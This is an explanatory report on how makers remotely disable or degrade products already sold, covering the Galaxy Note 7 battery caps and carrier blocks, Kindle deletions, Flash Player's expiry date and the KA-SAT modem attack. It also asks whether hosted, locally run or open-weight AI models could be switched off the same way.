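# Remote disablement and forced degradation of devices already sold, and whether locally run AI models could be switched off the same way

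## What it means to disable a product after it has been sold

Many products, from phones to door locks, stay connected to their makers after the sale, and a maker can use that connection to limit or disable them. In December 2016, Samsung announced a software update that would stop the remaining Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States from charging, because their batteries were dangerously unstable (Fortune, 2016). Samsung said customers had already returned more than 93 percent of the recalled phones. In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles, its e-book readers, and refunded the price. An Amazon spokesman said the company that had put the books on sale did not hold the rights to them (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*). In 2016, Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, closed the online service behind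 the Revolv hub, a $299 box that let people run their lights, locks and thermostats from one phone app. Nest refunded buyers, and staff at the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, closed their investigation without recommending action (FTC, 2016).

Remote disablement means making a product stop working after a customer has it, by a command, an update or the closing of a service it needs. Samsung did this by sending out new software, Amazon by removing files, and Nest by switching off the remote servers its hub needed to work. The practice is also called bricking, because a dead device is about as useful as a brick. Aaron Perzanowski, who writes on digital ownership, used that word for Nest's decision in *FTC's Revolv investigation* on perzanow.ski.

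Forced degradation means reducing what a product can do, short of disabling it, without the owner's free choice. For example, an update might let a phone's battery fill only halfway, so that the phone still works but for half as long. The term does not apply if the owner sets a charging limit in the phone's own menu to make the battery last more years, but it does if the owner must accept the limit or lose security updates. Which of the two terms fits can depend on what counts as the product. Deleting a copy of *1984* from a Kindle slightly degraded the device, but the buyer lost the whole book.

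Makers of older goods could not disable them after selling them. In *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), FTC staff contrasted unconnected products, which last until they physically fail, with connected ones, which may lose functions, become insecure or stop working once the maker ends software support. The staff checked the product pages of 184 connected products, including hearing aids, smoke detectors and children's toothbrushes. On 163 of them (88.6 percent), they could not find how long support would last, so most buyers cannot tell this when they buy. Ending support differs from disabling a device, because a device that no longer gets updates works until something else breaks it, perhaps years later, whereas a maker that closes a service the device needs decides when it stops working.

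### Hazard containment and function withdrawal

Makers can send the same command for different reasons. Hazard containment disables or degrades a device to prevent harm from a defect, as with the Note 7. Function withdrawal does so for the maker's or a third party's commercial or legal reasons, as with the Orwell deletions, which served a copyright holder, and the Revolv closure, which served Nest's own business.

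A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if the product had kept working. A Note 7 might have burned somebody, possibly a neighbour or fellow passenger who never bought one. A copy of *1984* left on a Kindle would have hurt nobody physically, but a rights holder would have gone unpaid. The answer affects how much anyone can fairly ask of the owner. If a defect endangers other people, the owner's wish to keep the product cannot be decisive, and delay can lead to injuries. If the dispute is over money or rights, the maker usually has time to give notice, negotiate or wait for a court.

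Calling an action containment or function withdrawal does not settle whether the maker acted well. A maker can contain a real hazard clumsily, by disabling a device when a lower power limit would have been enough, or withdraw a function fairly, with long notice and a refund. Many cases are also mixed. Suppose a maker shuts down the service behind an old door lock, citing a hole in the lock's software that burglars could use, and fixing the hole would cost more than the product line earns. The maker then has both a real security reason and a financial one. A sensible rule is to count the action as containment only to the extent that it is needed to address the defect. If cutting the lock's internet connection closes the hole, and the keypad would have gone on working safely without it, then disabling the keypad too is function withdrawal, even if the maker cites security.

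*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which governs the safety of consumer goods, defines "withdrawal" as keeping a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The term does not cover taking functions away from a product somebody already owns.

### A recall needs the owner to act

The usual remedy for dangerous goods already sold is a recall, which the same regulation defines as "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that a consumer already has. The company must notify directly every affected customer it can identify. The written notice must tell people to stop using the product immediately, and it may not soften the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". The company must then offer a free remedy, normally a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. All of this is addressed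 to the owner, and the product itself goes on working exactly as before until the owner does something. (An update that spoils a device so that its owner sends it back would arguably fit the definition as well, since its aim is the return.)

Owners often do nothing when a product is recalled. The European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021), which included a survey and experiments with some 10,000 people in ten member states, notes that a recall reduces harm only if people return the product or at least stop using it. Many never hear of the recall, and others set the notice aside because responding takes too much effort. The researchers estimated that injuries from recalled products still in people's hands cost about €378 million across the EU in 2019. They found that contacting owners directly was the most effective way to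 get a response, and that it could have saved €73 million of that compared with general advertising.

Estimates of how many recalled products come back vary widely depending on what is counted. *Too Much to Recall* (2024), from the US consumer group the Public Interest Network, estimates that people return or discard only 6 to 10 percent of recalled products. Williams's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018), written for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator for household goods, gives an overall correction rate of 65 percent across 865 closed cases. That rate includes corrections by manufacturers, distributors and retailers, who can pull unsold stock without persuading anybody, so it shows little about the units in people's homes, the ones a remote switch would disable.

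Recalls work better for cars than for toys or toasters because cars are expensive and owners must register them, so the maker knows whom to write to. Even so, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that 60 percent of the vehicles major makers recalled in the United States between 2014 and 2018 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. The rest were still unrepaired, or at least unaccounted for, after a year or more of letters offering free repairs.

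A manufacturer can also repair a product over the air. In April 2026 Tesla learned that a new software version could leave the rear-view camera image blank for up to 11 seconds after a car woke up, and it sent out a corrected version the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which Tesla filed on May 21, more than 99.92 percent of the 218,868 affected cars had already installed the fix, leaving at most about 175 without it. Tesla planned to mail letters to owners on July 3, weeks after nearly all the cars had been fixed.

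The two car figures are not directly comparable, and the Tesla figure overstates how many cars an over-the-air update would usually reach. The recall covered only cars that had run the faulty version, so nearly all of them had been online and taking updates within the past few weeks. A recall of every car of a certain age would include some that have been offline since the last software release. Drivers also had good reason to want this update, since it restored a camera. A maker that used the same route to switch a product off should expect some owners to look for ways to refuse. Still, NHTSA officials told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that over-the-air software can fix the defects in a growing number of recalls.

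A maker can disable a device remotely without the owner having to read a letter and mail the device back, as in a recall by post. The device only has to be powered on, connected and able to accept the maker's software, so this works even if the owner would have ignored or refused a recall. Remote disablement also takes away the owner's choice to keep using the device, which a recall leaves in place.

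### AI models on a company's servers and on one's own machine

Whether anyone could switch off an AI model in the same way depends largely on where the model is. The kind of model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers go through enormous amounts of text, predict each next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. The weights stay fixed after training. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a long series of steps to get a probability for each possible next word fragment, picks one, and repeats the process for the next fragment.

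The weights are therefore a file. A model with eight billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and the computation itself doesn't require a connection to the company that trained it.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over a network. ChatGPT, for example, runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and its weights never leave them. The provider can limit or retire such a model on its own machines. For users, this resembles the Revolv closure, except that Revolv's customers had bought a $299 device.

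A locally run model has its weights on hardware the user controls. For example, a translation app with the language downloaded in advance can still translate menus without a signal, because the whole calculation happens on the phone.

An open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, has weights that its developer has published for anyone to download. A student can download one of the smaller versions in a few minutes, run it on a laptop, and give a friend a copy on a memory stick, and the copy will work as well as the original.

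"Open-weight" describes how the developer released a model, and "locally run" describes where a given copy is running, so a model can be both or only one. A company may host an open-weight model on its servers and sell access to it, while the translation app's model runs locally even though its maker never published the weights. This difference matters for disablement. The app has an update channel, the route by which a maker sends software or commands to devices in use, so its maker could send a new version that removes the language pack. The student's file has no update channel. It is data and ordinarily contains no program that could check for instructions, and the software that runs it may come from people with no tie to the developer.

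Under the EU's AI Act, recalling an AI system can mean getting it back, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it, which would include disabling it remotely. This definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is broader than the one in the consumer-goods regulation. It covers systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition therefore easily covers an order to recall a firm's recruitment software, but it fits poorly with an order aimed at the student's laptop.

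### Four questions for anyone who orders, carries out or judges a disablement

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 1,000 Wi-Fi electric heaters and then discovers that the thermostat can stick and let the casing overheat. It is considering switching the heaters off remotely.

To disable heaters remotely after selling them, the maker must be able to send them a command, and the heaters must carry it out. Some buyers never connected the heater to their Wi-Fi, so no command will arrive. Others may have installed their own software that does not respond to the maker's commands. The same two problems arise with an AI model, except that the maker may need to reach an app, an operating system or a bare file on a disk.

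The maker could show a warning, cap the heater at half power or shut it down completely. If half power never gets the casing hot enough to burn anything, a complete shutdown restricts the owner more than the hazard requires. But in the first days after a fire, the maker may not understand the fault well enough to know that. For an AI model, the choice might be between blocking one kind of request and blocking all requests.

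Disabling a faulty heater may leave a flat without heat in January. Judging whether the action is legitimate requires knowing who ordered it and on what evidence, whether owners had warning and a refund or a replacement, and how somebody could object. The distinction between hazard containment and function withdrawal matters a great deal to this judgment. It will be harder to draw for AI, because a thermostat that sticks is plainly defective, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a model that answers a dangerous question is defective or just being misused.

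The remaining active copies are the devices or model copies still running after returns and the disabling action, and a published success rate may not show how many there are. *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (NHTSA, 2025) gives a formula for cars that divides the vehicles repaired by the vehicles recalled, after subtracting those the maker reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach. This is a fair way to grade a manufacturer's effort but a poor measure of danger. Suppose a company sells 1,000 heaters that can overheat, 100 of them go abroad, and the company disables 720 of the rest. The formula gives 720 out of 900, or 80 percent, but 280 heaters remain active, including the 100 abroad, which can still overheat. The heater company at least knows how many it sold. The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads but not the copies people made from them,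 so it can't calculate how many remain.

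## How a remote switch reaches a device and makes it obey

To shut down its overheating heaters remotely, the manufacturer needs a record of which heaters exist, an update channel that reaches them, a command they will accept as genuine, a component inside each heater that carries out the command, and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older software. Engineers developed most of this for repairs. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes how such parts fit together in small connected devices. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Firmware is the software built into a device. An update that disables a heater would take the same route as one that fixes its clock.

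### The parts of a switch

A maker can monitor its devices with a status tracker, a program that runs partly on the device and partly on a server. The device's part reports its hardware and software version. The server's part announces new versions, can start an installation, and records which devices have finished. Without a tracker, the heater company could still publish a disabling update and wait for heaters to pick it up, but it wouldn't know how many had. It would also have trouble limiting the update to certain heaters, such as those with sticking thermostats from one supplier. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* recommends an identifier for each class of device, which can be as specific as the hardware revision or the batch of chips, partly because firmware meant for one type of device can leave another inoperable.

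The command then has to reach the device. Some devices poll, meaning they check a server at intervals, so a heater that checks once a day may shut down a day late. In other systems the server pushes the command to the device. This is faster, but home routers usually block connections from outside unless the device has kept one open. Neither method reaches heaters that are not on Wi-Fi. Another company may also control the channel. US phone carriers distributed the update that stopped the Note 7 from charging. *T-Mobile Starts Sending Out Killer Update for Samsung Galaxy Note 7* (Pressman, 2016) reported that T-Mobile began in late December and Sprint planned to start on 8 January.

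If a heater obeyed any message it received, anyone who got onto the channel could turn it off. Makers prevent this with digital signatures. The maker uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature for each command. The heater checks that the signature fits the command using a matching public key, stored in it at the factory. The public key cannot produce signatures, so taking a heater apart does not help a forger, and changing a single character of the command makes the signature invalid. For a software update, the maker signs a short file, the manifest, which contains a digital fingerprint of the new software and can also specify the type of device, so one signature covers both.

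A maker that loses its private key can no longer send its heaters anything they will accept, including repairs. A thief who copies the key can do whatever the maker could. Moran and colleagues point out that a firmware update is "by definition, remote code execution", a term security engineers also use for one of the most serious kinds of break-in. An owner whose device accepts a company's updates relies on that company to keep intruders out.

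A genuine command works only if some part of the device acts on it, and it is harder to evade if the owner can't easily replace that part. If the heater's shut-off existed only in its phone app, the owner could ignore the app and turn the knob. In small devices, the part that acts on the command is often the bootloader, the program that runs first at start-up and chooses what other software to run. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes a strict version for phones. The phone computes a fingerprint of its system software and compares it with a value signed under a key it trusts, and if the two differ at start-up, the phone does not start. An owner therefore can't just edit the disabling instructions out of an update, although some makers let owners unlock this check. The part that enforces the command can also impose a partial limit, such as a cap on how far a battery charges.

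Signatures alone do not stop an owner from going back to last month's software, because the maker signed that too. Android phones typically prevent this by recording the newest version they have run in storage that reveals tampering, and refusing to start anything older. Android presents this as a defence against attackers, who might reinstall an old version with a known security flaw, but the same check stops owners from undoing a degradation. It also means that if the heater company disables the wrong batch by mistake, it can't tell customers to reinstall the old version, and has to reissue the old behaviour under a higher version number. A device that has been offline for a long time is harder to protect, because it has no record of the versions it missed and may accept an outdated one as new.

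Moran and colleagues list as a threat a manufacturer's update that removes, without the owner's approval, a feature the owner bought the device for. One remedy they describe is a device that requires proof of approval from two parties, such as the software's author and whoever has the right to decide that it is fit for use. A heater that needed its owner's approval would resist function withdrawal, but it would also let a careless owner refuse the shutdown and keep running a fire hazard in a block of flats.

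### Four ways to build the switch

Designs differ mainly in what a device does when it receives no signal from the maker, either because the owner disconnected it or because the maker's server has failed.

| Design | A device that stays offline | If the maker's server fails | A common way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed command | Keeps working | Devices keep working, and no new commands go out | Block the connection |
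| Blocklist the device fetches | Keeps using its last list | Depends on whether the check fails open or closed | Block the download |
| Lease | Stops when the lease runs out | Stops when the lease runs out | Set the clock back, or remove the check |
| Expiry date in the software | Stops on the date | No effect | Install a version without the date |

In June 2010, Google pushed a command to customers' Android phones that removed two apps. A security researcher had built the apps, which misrepresented their purpose to attract downloads. The researcher had already withdrawn them from Google's app store, and most users had uninstalled them. Cannings (2010), writing for Google in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, explained that the company deleted the remaining copies under the store's terms of service and that users are notified when this happens. Cannings described the feature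 as a protection against dangerous apps, but wrote that these two were not designed for malicious use and were "practically useless". According to Oberheide (2010), in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android*, this was apparently the first time Google had used the feature. Oberheide, a security researcher, also found that the phones would accept a matching command to install an app, so whoever controlled the removal command could also add software.

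A device can fetch a list of things it should no longer accept instead of waiting for a command. Web browsers do this with certificates, the signed files a browser uses to check that it has reached the real website. If a thief steals a website's private key, the organisation that issued the website's certificate has to revoke it, and browsers need to find out. A browser can download a list of revoked certificates, or it can check with the issuer each time it encounters a certificate, using a system called OCSP.

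Asking each time gives a more current answer, but it has two weaknesses that would carry over to other products. First, *Intent to End OCSP Service*, from the nonprofit certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, notes that most OCSP software goes ahead if it gets no answer, so an attacker who controls the victim's connection could defeat the check by blocking the request. Second, the issuer learns which website a person at a particular internet address is visiting. Let's Encrypt gave this privacy risk as its main reason for closing its OCSP service, and it switched to lists alone in August 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). A heater that asked the maker for permission every time it came on would similarly reveal when somebody was at home. Checking a downloaded list would avoid this, although the list would always be slightly out of date.

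Lists can fail as well, and certificate issuers increasingly rely on expiry. ISRG, the parent organisation of Let's Encrypt, describes revocation as historically unreliable and offers certificates that last only six days and contain no address for checking revocation. If somebody steals the key, the certificate soon expires. Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but industry rules will cap the lifetime at 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. A short certificate that must be renewed repeatedly is in effect a lease, and a website often needs software to renew it automatically.

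### How long a revoked copy keeps running

A lease is permission to run that expires after a set time unless the maker renews it. Microsoft 365 Apps, the subscription versions of Word, Excel and similar programs, use one. Microsoft says the computer contacts the company's servers every day, or each time the user signs in, to verify and extend the licence. If the computer stays offline for more than 30 days, the user can still view and print documents but can't edit or create them. The programs work fully again once the computer reconnects and the servers reactivate them.

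Suppose a product has a 30-day lease that each copy renews daily at noon, and the maker decides to revoke a copy a minute after it renews on 1 March. If the owner leaves the copy connected, the maker can cancel its lease at the next contact, on 2 March. If the owner disconnects it from the network, it keeps running until the lease expires at noon on 31 March. Owners trying to avoid the shut-off can therefore get up to 30 more days of use.

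Suppose the maker's servers break down just before noon on 2 March. An honest customer's copy, last renewed almost a day earlier, has about 29 days left. If the servers come back within that time, the customer may never notice. If they stay down longer, every copy stops, even for customers who have paid and done nothing wrong.

The longest a revoked copy can keep running is nearly the same as the longest server outage a legitimate copy is sure to survive, because a copy cannot distinguish a broken server from an unplugged cable. If the lease lasts L days and each copy renews every i days, a revoked copy stops within L days, and a legitimate copy survives an outage of at least L − i days. With a seven-day lease renewed daily, a revoked copy would stop within a week, but an outage of just over six days would begin to stop legitimate copies. With a one-day lease renewed hourly, a server failure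 on Friday night would disable every copy by Saturday night. Renewing more often helps only slightly, because no copy can survive an outage longer than L days. The maker has to choose how much delay in stopping revoked copies it will accept to protect legitimate ones from its own server failures, and the same would be true of a lease on an AI model or chip.

The right lease length depends on the product and its users. Losing a heater for a weekend in January would do more harm than losing a photo editor. Microsoft lets some organisations allow up to six months offline for people who must stay disconnected, such as staff in secure environments. A revoked copy on one of those computers could presumably keep working for months. Any lease also needs a clock that the owner can't set back, because otherwise the owner could extend the 30 days indefinitely.

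### Adobe Flash Player's built-in expiry date

A maker can also write an expiry date into the software, so that it stops working on that date without the maker having to reach the device again. Adobe did this with Flash Player, a browser add-on that for years ran much of the web's animation, video and games, and that many organisations also used for internal tools.

Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and from 12 January 2021 the player blocked Flash content from running. Adobe said the block would help protect users' systems because it would issue no more security patches, and argued that more than three years' notice had given people enough time to move to newer web standards. Browser makers disabled Flash separately. Adobe let business administrators exempt listed websites from its block, so the latest player would still work there in browsers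 that had not disabled it. It strongly discouraged this and offered no support for it, though customers could buy support from another company, HARMAN.

Only the last version of the player contained the date. This mattered at a railway depot in Dalian, in north-eastern China, where staff lost access to the local dispatch system on the morning of 12 January. TechNode (2021), a news site that covers Chinese technology, reconstructed what happened from a minute-by-minute bulletin that the depot had posted online and later deleted. Staff identified Adobe's block as the cause by 8:16 and began restoring an older version of Flash from a backup. By 10 in the evening most computers were back in their earlier state, but automatic updates then disabled Flash again. Staff had the first station working at about one in the morning, and the whole job took some 20 hours.

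There is only weak evidence that the failure stopped trains. Apple Daily's *As Adobe Flash stops running, so do some railroads in China* (2021) reported that Dalian's railways shut down completely until the authorities installed a pirated version of Flash. According to TechNode, the original post about the incident was deleted and replaced with a short official statement that the problem was limited to newer computers at the depot and affected no trains. The railway had reason to play the problem down after readers mocked the original post, so its statement alone doesn't settle the matter. But the original post, which was written to make the staff's efforts sound heroic, describes trouble with computers and a printer, and it would probably have mentioned a citywide stoppage. The evidence supports about 20 hours of disrupted office systems, and both accounts agree that staff got Flash working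 again with a different copy.

Staff could do this because Flash on those computers had no effective rollback protection. But the update channel was still open, and an update undid their work the same evening. To escape an expiry date for good, an owner has to restore the old software and stop updates, which also cuts off fixes. An expiry date meant to improve security can therefore leave the people who evade it less secure than before. Adobe warned that unauthorised copies of Flash were a common source of malware, and users who could no longer get the player from Adobe might well turn to them.

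The date also takes effect whether or not anyone is ready. If a maker learns in time that a railway or hospital still depends on the program, it can send out a new version with a later date, but only to computers that still accept its updates. Moran and colleagues advise that when a maker stops issuing updates for a device, the last valid firmware should have no expiry date. Adobe included one because it wanted the player to stop working.

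### Counting the copies that remain

Suppose a maker has sold N units and customers have returned a share r of them. The maker sends a disabling command, which reaches a share p of the units still out. Of the owners it reaches, a share b find a way round it. The number of units still working is then:

**remaining active copies = N(1 − r)(1 − p(1 − b))**

The first part, N(1 − r), is the number of units customers have kept. The command stops a share p(1 − b) of these, and the rest go on working.

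Samsung said that 93 percent of Note 7 phones in the United States were returned. At that rate, customers would keep 70,000 out of a million phones. If, for illustration, the command reached 90 percent of those, it would reach 63,000 phones and miss 7,000. If 2 percent of the owners it reached got round it, another 1,260 phones would stay active, for a total of 8,260.

In this example, the command never reached about 85 percent of the phones that still work. Halving the share of owners who get round it would reduce the number of working phones by only 630, whereas raising its reach from 90 to 95 percent would reduce it by 3,430. The recall made a bigger difference than either change would, because the same command would have left 118,000 phones working if nobody had returned one.

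As with Tesla's camera fix, the share of customers who install an ordinary update is a poor guide to the reach, p, which covers only the people who kept their phones. A maker that assumed a reach of 99 percent would expect 2,086 active phones when the true number might be 8,260. However, the formula counts a phone lying in a drawer as active, though it endangers nobody while its battery is flat. Reach also grows as more phones come online, so the count of active phones should be higher on the first day than a month later.

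If every copy had a lease from the day of sale, the maker could stop the remaining copies without reaching them, by not renewing their leases. Once the leases had run out, p would in effect be 1, and with the other figures unchanged, only the 1,400 copies whose owners had got round the check would still work. But owners who had never had trouble with the maker would also depend on its servers. When an expiry date is added in an update, as with Flash, p is the share of copies that received the version containing the date.

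### The switch as a target

A maker that reaches more devices and blocks more ways around the command also makes the switch more useful to an intruder. If the command in the example worked equally well on all million phones, someone who stole the ability to send it could disable 882,000 of them before any recall began.

Remote commands can disable devices without a software update. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders got into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that they used it to send legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to get online. Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network, including most of those previously active in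 Ukraine. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that 5,800 wind turbines in Germany also malfunctioned.

Viasat said it had found no evidence that the intruders had used its normal process for distributing software. Signing software updates would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the commands came by another route that the modems also accepted. Every route that can stop a device needs protection, including the tools that support staff use to restart it or change its settings. That protection does little against an intruder who holds the credentials of somebody entitled to use the route, because the intruder's commands look exactly like the maker's.

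A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors in about five weeks, because for many customers that was the quickest way back online. Viasat sold the service through wholesalers and usually had no direct dealings with its users, so it also relied on distributors to work out whose modems had failed. A maker planning a remote switch should test how customers would recover if someone misused the switch, including customers who can't get online to read the instructions.

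More recently, in March 2026, intruders attacked Stryker, a US medical technology company. According to an anonymous source cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site on computer crime, they appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage staff devices, to remotely wipe every device connected to it. The remote wipe command is meant for lost or stolen devices. A week later the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to protect such systems better. Its advice included giving each administrator only the permissions the job needs and requiring a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices.

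Requiring a second approval prevents an intruder from sending the command with a single stolen account. It also delays the command slightly, which matters if heaters are catching fire, so the maker needs at least two authorised people available at any hour. Sending the command to one device in a hundred first would also limit the damage, and might expose an honest mistake before it reached every device. An intruder would skip that step if the same account could change the schedule, so a separate system has to enforce the limit.

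## Containing a fire hazard in the Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung put the Galaxy Note 7 on sale on 19 August 2016, and batteries soon began catching fire in several countries. On 2 September it stopped sales and announced a recall of 2.5 million phones. Over the next six months it limited how far the phones could charge, worked with carriers to cut them off from mobile networks, and in some countries stopped them from charging at all. The restrictions differed by country, so their effects can be compared to some extent. In the United States, the largest carrier at first refused to pass on the final update.

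### The replacement phones caught fire too

A lithium-ion battery stores energy in two thin sheets, the positive and negative electrodes, which a separator keeps apart. If the sheets touch, the battery short-circuits and can start a fire. Samsung used batteries from its own Samsung SDI and from another company, Amperex Technology. Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) describes a briefing where Samsung showed a scan of an early phone in which a corner of the battery's pouch pressed on the sheets and bent the negative one. Samsung had found this fault by mid-September 2016 and moved all battery production to Amperex, whose batteries did not have it.

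The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a formal recall of about 1 million phones on 15 September. Samsung had received 92 US reports of overheating, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016). Owners could choose a refund, a different phone or a new Note 7 with another battery. Fortune reported in *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016) that by 27 September Samsung had recovered more than 60 percent of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, and that about 90 percent of customers in the exchange programme had chosen another Note 7.

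Then the replacements began catching fire. Samsung did not yet know the cause when it stopped production, sales and exchanges on 10 October and ended the model for good the next day. It later traced these fires to welds that left sharp burrs inside some of Amperex's batteries. In some phones a burr had cut through the insulation and the separator. On 13 October the recall grew to about 1.9 million phones, including every replacement, according to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016). Customers who had exchanged their phones in September now had to return the replacements too. In South Korea alone, customers had exchanged 352,000 phones by 10 October, according to The Korea Times (2016).

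Any one owner was unlikely to have a fire. The October notice listed 96 reports of overheating in the United States, about one for every 20,000 phones. The count is rough because it included 23 reports made since the September recall, leaving 73 from before it, fewer than the 92 announced at the time. The number of burns also fell, from 26 to 13, perhaps because Samsung had ruled some reports out. Still, someone whose phone had worked normally for two months had little reason to feel in danger. But other people shared the risk, and one Note 7 had forced the evacuation of a Southwest Airlines plane.

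### Capping the battery at 60 percent

Samsung announced its first remote restriction on 13 September, two days before the US recall. In *Samsung encouraging Note 7 replacements*, Yoon (2016) reported from South Korea that a software update would stop the phones from charging beyond 2,100 milliampere-hours, 60 percent of the battery's capacity. A battery with less charge has less energy to release if it short-circuits. Samsung New Zealand (2016) told customers that the cap "may help reduce the risk" but still advised them to turn off their phones and exchange them.

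The cap was also meant to get phones returned. When Samsung sent it to Europe later that month, its European marketing chief, David Lowes, described it as a call to action (Toh, 2016, *Here's When Samsung Expects to Relaunch the Note 7 in Europe*). An owner who had ignored the news would notice the battery running out by mid-afternoon.

In New Zealand, Samsung capped charging only on the original phones and told customers that their new Note 7s would be unaffected. It believed it had found the fault, so it let the replacements charge fully until some of them caught fire too. A maker that is unsure of its diagnosis could also cap the replacements for the first few weeks. That would annoy customers who had just been promised a safe phone, but it would limit the damage if the replacements were also defective.

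After the second recall, Samsung extended the cap. A mandatory update for Europe started on 31 October, according to Android Authority's *Samsung issuing update to European Note 7s limiting battery to 60%* (2016). On 4 November the company announced the same limit for the United States, with a reminder that would appear whenever an owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen, eWeek reported. Australian phones also got the cap that month.

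Whether an owner could refuse depended on the country. Yoon had described the Korean update as obligatory, but DW's *Samsung limits Note 7 battery* (2016) reported newspaper advertisements asking Koreans to agree to the update. Lee's *Samsung tightens Note 7 battery restrictions here* (2017) reported that Samsung still could not force updates on Korean users in January 2017.

### Blocking the phones from networks and aircraft

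A carrier can restrict a phone without changing anything on it. Every mobile phone has an identifying number, the IMEI, and a network can refuse service to any number on a blacklist. Carriers normally use blacklists to make stolen phones less valuable. New Zealand's carriers used the same system to block every remaining Note 7 from 18 November 2016, according to the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum's *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry*. An estimated "few hundred" phones were still in use there, according to SlashGear's *Galaxy Note 7 Will Soon Be Blacklisted By New Zealand Carriers*. Australia's three network operators, Telstra, Optus and Vodafone, and the smaller companies that resell their service did the same on 15 December, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Samsung Is Cutting The Galaxy Note7 Off From Australian Mobile Networks* (2016).

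A network block works even if the phone's owner refuses every update, but it doesn't affect the battery. An owner could still charge a blacklisted Note 7 and use it at home over Wi-Fi, with the same risk of fire. The block reduces the danger only by making the phone less worth keeping. The head of New Zealand's carrier forum presented it as a step that should help bring in the remaining handsets.

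Canada combined both methods. Samsung Canada (2016) announced on 7 December that it would limit the battery and turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth from 12 December, and that the phones would lose mobile service three days later. It sent owners daily notifications and reminded them that they could not legally sell or give away a recalled phone. About 4,000 of roughly 39,000 Canadian phones had not yet been returned, according to Android Central's *Canadians won't be able to use a Note 7 on any network*.

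Samsung Canada promised that the phones would still be able to dial 9-1-1. Australian carriers later faced the reverse problem with phones that otherwise worked normally but could not reach the emergency number when particular networks were down. In October 2025, Optus told customers that it had to block these phones, which included Samsung models (Optus, 2025). Under Australian rules, it had to notify the customer within five business days of identifying such a phone and block it 28 to 35 days after that. The notice period gives people time to buy another phone, but during those weeks their current one may fail in an emergency.

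US authorities banned the Note 7 from aircraft, whether in a pocket, a bag or the cargo hold. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Hazardous Materials* (2016), took effect at noon Eastern time on 15 October. Airlines had to warn passengers immediately before boarding and turn away anyone who would not give up the phone. A passenger who discovered one in flight had to switch it off, disable any alarm that might turn it on, and keep it on their person instead of in the overhead locker.

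On 8 September the Federal Aviation Administration urged passengers not to turn on or charge the phone on board, and later guidance covered cargo and hand luggage. The ban that followed in October relied on a power to act without notice or a hearing against an "imminent hazard", meaning a danger likely to cause serious harm before an ordinary proceeding could finish. An order under that power can go only as far as needed to end the danger, so this one covered phones on planes but not phones at home.

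The ban covered every Note 7, online or not, and did not depend on Samsung's software, but airline staff had to rely largely on passengers to admit they had one. The ban remained in force, but according to Engadget's *Airlines no longer need to warn passengers about Galaxy Note 7* (2017), airlines stopped announcing it in January 2017, when officials judged that the public knew about it.

### Verizon's refusal and the January shutdown

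Samsung announced the final US update on 9 December and planned to start sending it on 19 December. The update would stop the phones from charging and also cut them off from mobile networks. Verizon, the largest US carrier, refused to send it. It said the update would put people with no other phone at greater risk, and it didn't want to leave anyone unable to reach family, doctors or emergency services during the holiday travel season. Pressman (2016) reported the refusal the same day in *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*.

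In its statement, Samsung told owners to power down the phone immediately and get a refund or exchange. Anyone who did so would not be depending on a Note 7 in an emergency. But the update was aimed at people who had not followed that advice, and some of them might have had no other phone, so Verizon's concern was still valid.

*Samsung to Send Out Note7 Software Update to Totally Disable Charging* (Rash, 2016) reports that T-Mobile said it would send the update on 27 December to keep its customers safe. AT&T texted Note 7 users that their phones would stop recharging on 5 January. Sprint, due to start on 8 January, offered to exchange any Note 7, wherever the owner had bought it. All three dates fell after Christmas, which answered part of Verizon's objection.

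A week after refusing to send the update, Verizon (2016) announced that it would do so on 5 January, the same day as AT&T and three days before Sprint. It again cited people's need to reach help over the holidays. The delay gave owners almost three more weeks to find another phone, but anyone still without one on 5 January would face the problem Verizon had described in December.

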